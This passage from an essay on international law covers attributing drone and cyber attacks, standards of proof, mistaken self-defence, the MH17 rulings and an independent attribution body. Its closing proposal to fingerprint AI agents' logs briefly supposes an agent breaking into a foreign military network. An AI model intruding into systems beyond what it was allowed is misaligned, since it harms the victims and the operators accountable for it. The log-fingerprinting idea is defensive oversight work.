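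An accuser may therefore be able to win a case over a drone or an intrusion without identifying who was behind it, by proving that a government knew about the operation on its territory and failed to act. This rule is narrower than Clarke and Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory.

During the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker under the American flag, in October 1987, and a mine damaged the USS Samuel B. Roberts the following April. The United States blamed Iran, attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident and claimed self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either incident. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the Court considered this suggestive, not conclusive,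 since Iraq had been laying mines too.

The Court also observed that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. If courts require proof that the attacker was aiming at the victim's state, this reasoning could be a serious obstacle for the victim of a weapon that picks its own targets.

The Court has never expressed its standard of proof as a percentage. Bills examines how it requires "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations and is more flexible in other cases. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds an implicit standard for self-defence developing in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but argues that a later case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda left the standard unclear again. If "conclusive"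 means about 95 per cent certainty, neither figure for the militia's drone would be high enough.

Autonomous weapons could make proof easier by recording what their sensors detect, but some destroy that evidence when they strike. Leys gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto radars. If a Harpy attacked because an enemy radar had locked onto a target, and nothing else recorded the signal, Israel could not prove its claim of self-defence.

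Governments say they need to show much less proof when they only accuse another state. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have all said that international law doesn't oblige them to publish their evidence when they attribute a cyber operation. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, but its report is not binding. The Dutch government accepts, however, that a state needs adequate proof of an attack's source before it responds with force.

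### Striking back at the wrong state

The hardest case is an honest mistake. Suppose C attacks state A and frames B, and A strikes B on good evidence. The law treats A's mistake differently depending on how A responded.

A state can expel another state's diplomats or impose an embargo on it without legal proof, as long as no treaty forbids it, because a state doesn't need a reason to be unfriendly. Azerbaijan's withdrawal of its diplomats from Iran was therefore lawful regardless of who attacked Nakhchivan. A stronger response needs a legal justification. Chatham House notes that lawyers generally regard the right to take countermeasures as customary law.

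| | Countermeasures | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| What A may do | Suspend an obligation to B, for example by freezing its assets in breach of an agreement | Use necessary and proportionate force |
| What must have happened | A wrongful act by B | An armed attack or, on some views, an imminent one |
| Purpose | To make B stop and repair the harm | To stop or repel the attack |
| Procedure | Demand that B comply and offer to negotiate, except in urgent cases | Act at once if necessary, then report to the UN Security Council |
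| If B is innocent | A acts at its own risk | Disputed |

The International Law Commission (2001) says that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may have to answer for a mistake. The damage is usually limited, because countermeasures have to be reversible as far as possible. A state can unfreeze another's assets and pay for the loss, but it can't undo a missile strike.

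On the strict view, the same rule applies to self-defence. The Commission's draft commentary supports this, since it says countermeasures are no different in this respect from other circumstances that make a wrongful act lawful, which include self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court described the requirement that self-defence be necessary as "strict and objective". Leys concludes that a mistaken claim of self-defence is invalid, however reasonable, and cites the legal scholar David Linnan, who found little precedent for the opposite view.

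Supporters of a more lenient rule judge A by what it reasonably believed at the time. A government under attack can't wait for evidence that may surface years later, and the strict rule lets C turn A into a lawbreaker with a good enough forgery. Other branches of law take account of beliefs. A student thesis by Regojo Montero (2022) compares how four areas of international law treat mistakes of fact and finds their approaches fragmented. It deals with Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which Iran shot down in January 2020 after an air-defence crew mistook it for a threat.

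State practice doesn't settle the dispute. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after taking it for a military aircraft, killing 290 people. The United States later compensated the families without admitting legal responsibility. It could have done this while believing its mistake was lawful, or to avoid a ruling that it wasn't.

B's position is the best argument for the strict view. If a reasonable belief made A's strike lawful, B would have no right to resist an attack made in response to something C did, because a state can't claim self-defence against lawful self-defence. On the strict view, B may defend itself and A owes it reparation. This gives A a reason to check its evidence, but it won't stop the fighting if A mistakes B's lawful defence for a second attack.

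An excuse would be a compromise, because it accepts that the act was wrong but spares its author some of the consequences, whereas a justification makes the act lawful. Vidmar asks whether the law on the use of force has room for excuses, and notes that international law has no central court with compulsory jurisdiction to consider them case by case. A would therefore often judge its own mistake. Leys describes a similar idea, Rebecca Crootof's "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapon did without having to accept moral blame. The strict view has better support in existing law, but an excuse would do little harm if B kept its rights to self-defence and compensation.

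Machines make the lenient view harder to apply, because a system that strikes back by itself has no honest belief for a court to examine. Erskine and Miller warn that automatic responses to cyberattacks could start a war. Leys expects courts to rely more on objective facts, because nobody can question a weapon about its state of mind. Leys may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI could read much of its agents' written reasoning, and a court could examine such reasoning too. But the court would still have to decide whether officials reasonably trusted the machine.

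Retaliation can be illegal even when it hits the state responsible for the attack. Force in self-defence must be necessary to deal with an attack. Russia fired its Oreshnik missile 11 days after the alleged raid on Valdai. Even if Russia honestly believed the raid had happened, that would hardly justify the delay, and Russia had in any case invaded Ukraine.

### Eleven years to a judgment on flight MH17

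On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. US President Barack Obama said the next day that the missile had come from territory held by Russian-backed separatists. In 2018 international investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

International rulings on Russia's responsibility for the downing of Flight MH17 came only in 2025. On 12 May the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible too. It didn't need to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile, because Russia answered for both.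 The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this did not excuse Russia, which had not taken proper precautions to identify the target.

The second ruling came 4,010 days after the attack, about 300 times as long as the Cuban missile crisis lasted. Russia said it would ignore the judgment and challenged the aviation council's decision at the International Court of Justice. The *Oil Platforms* case at the same court took even longer. The United States attacked the platforms in 1987 and 1988. The court's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) records that Iran sued in November 1992, and the judgment came 11 years later.

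Such rulings can't guide a government during a crisis, but they may influence the next one. A finding that Russia supplied or directed the people behind one attack gives other governments a firmer basis for their first estimate of who is responsible when a similar weapon appears.

### An independent body to name the culprit

Some reformers want an international body that could identify attackers sooner. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate cyberattacks and publish evidence about state attackers. The same year, RAND's *Stateless Attribution* proposed a consortium of technical experts with no government members.

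An international inquiry can work fairly fast when there is wreckage. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The investigators had parts of a torpedo to examine, and they blamed North Korea 55 days after the sinking. That was too slow for the first days of a crisis but much faster than a court would have been.

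But North Korea denied responsibility, China and Russia did not accept the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming a culprit. A permanent body with government members could deadlock in the same way. A body without government members would avoid vetoes, but it might depend on money and data from Western technology companies, which would give Russia or China an easy reason to reject its conclusions.

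Secret intelligence is an even bigger difficulty. An intercepted order is often the best evidence of who directed an attack, and governments won't hand it to foreign experts who might reveal how it was intercepted. Without it, the body would have to rely mainly on technical traces. Private analysts working from such traces couldn't name the culprit in the Olympic attack for months.

A body with a smaller job would be more useful. It could keep reference samples of drone engines and examine wreckage that both sides agreed to hand over, as Iran and its neighbours might have done in the Gulf war. It could also store fingerprints of AI agents' logs. Companies would send these fingerprints every hour, without revealing what the logs contained. If an agent later broke into a foreign military network, the victim could check whether anyone had altered the logs since the company sent the fingerprints.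 The logs might still be incomplete, and the victim's government would need permission to read them.
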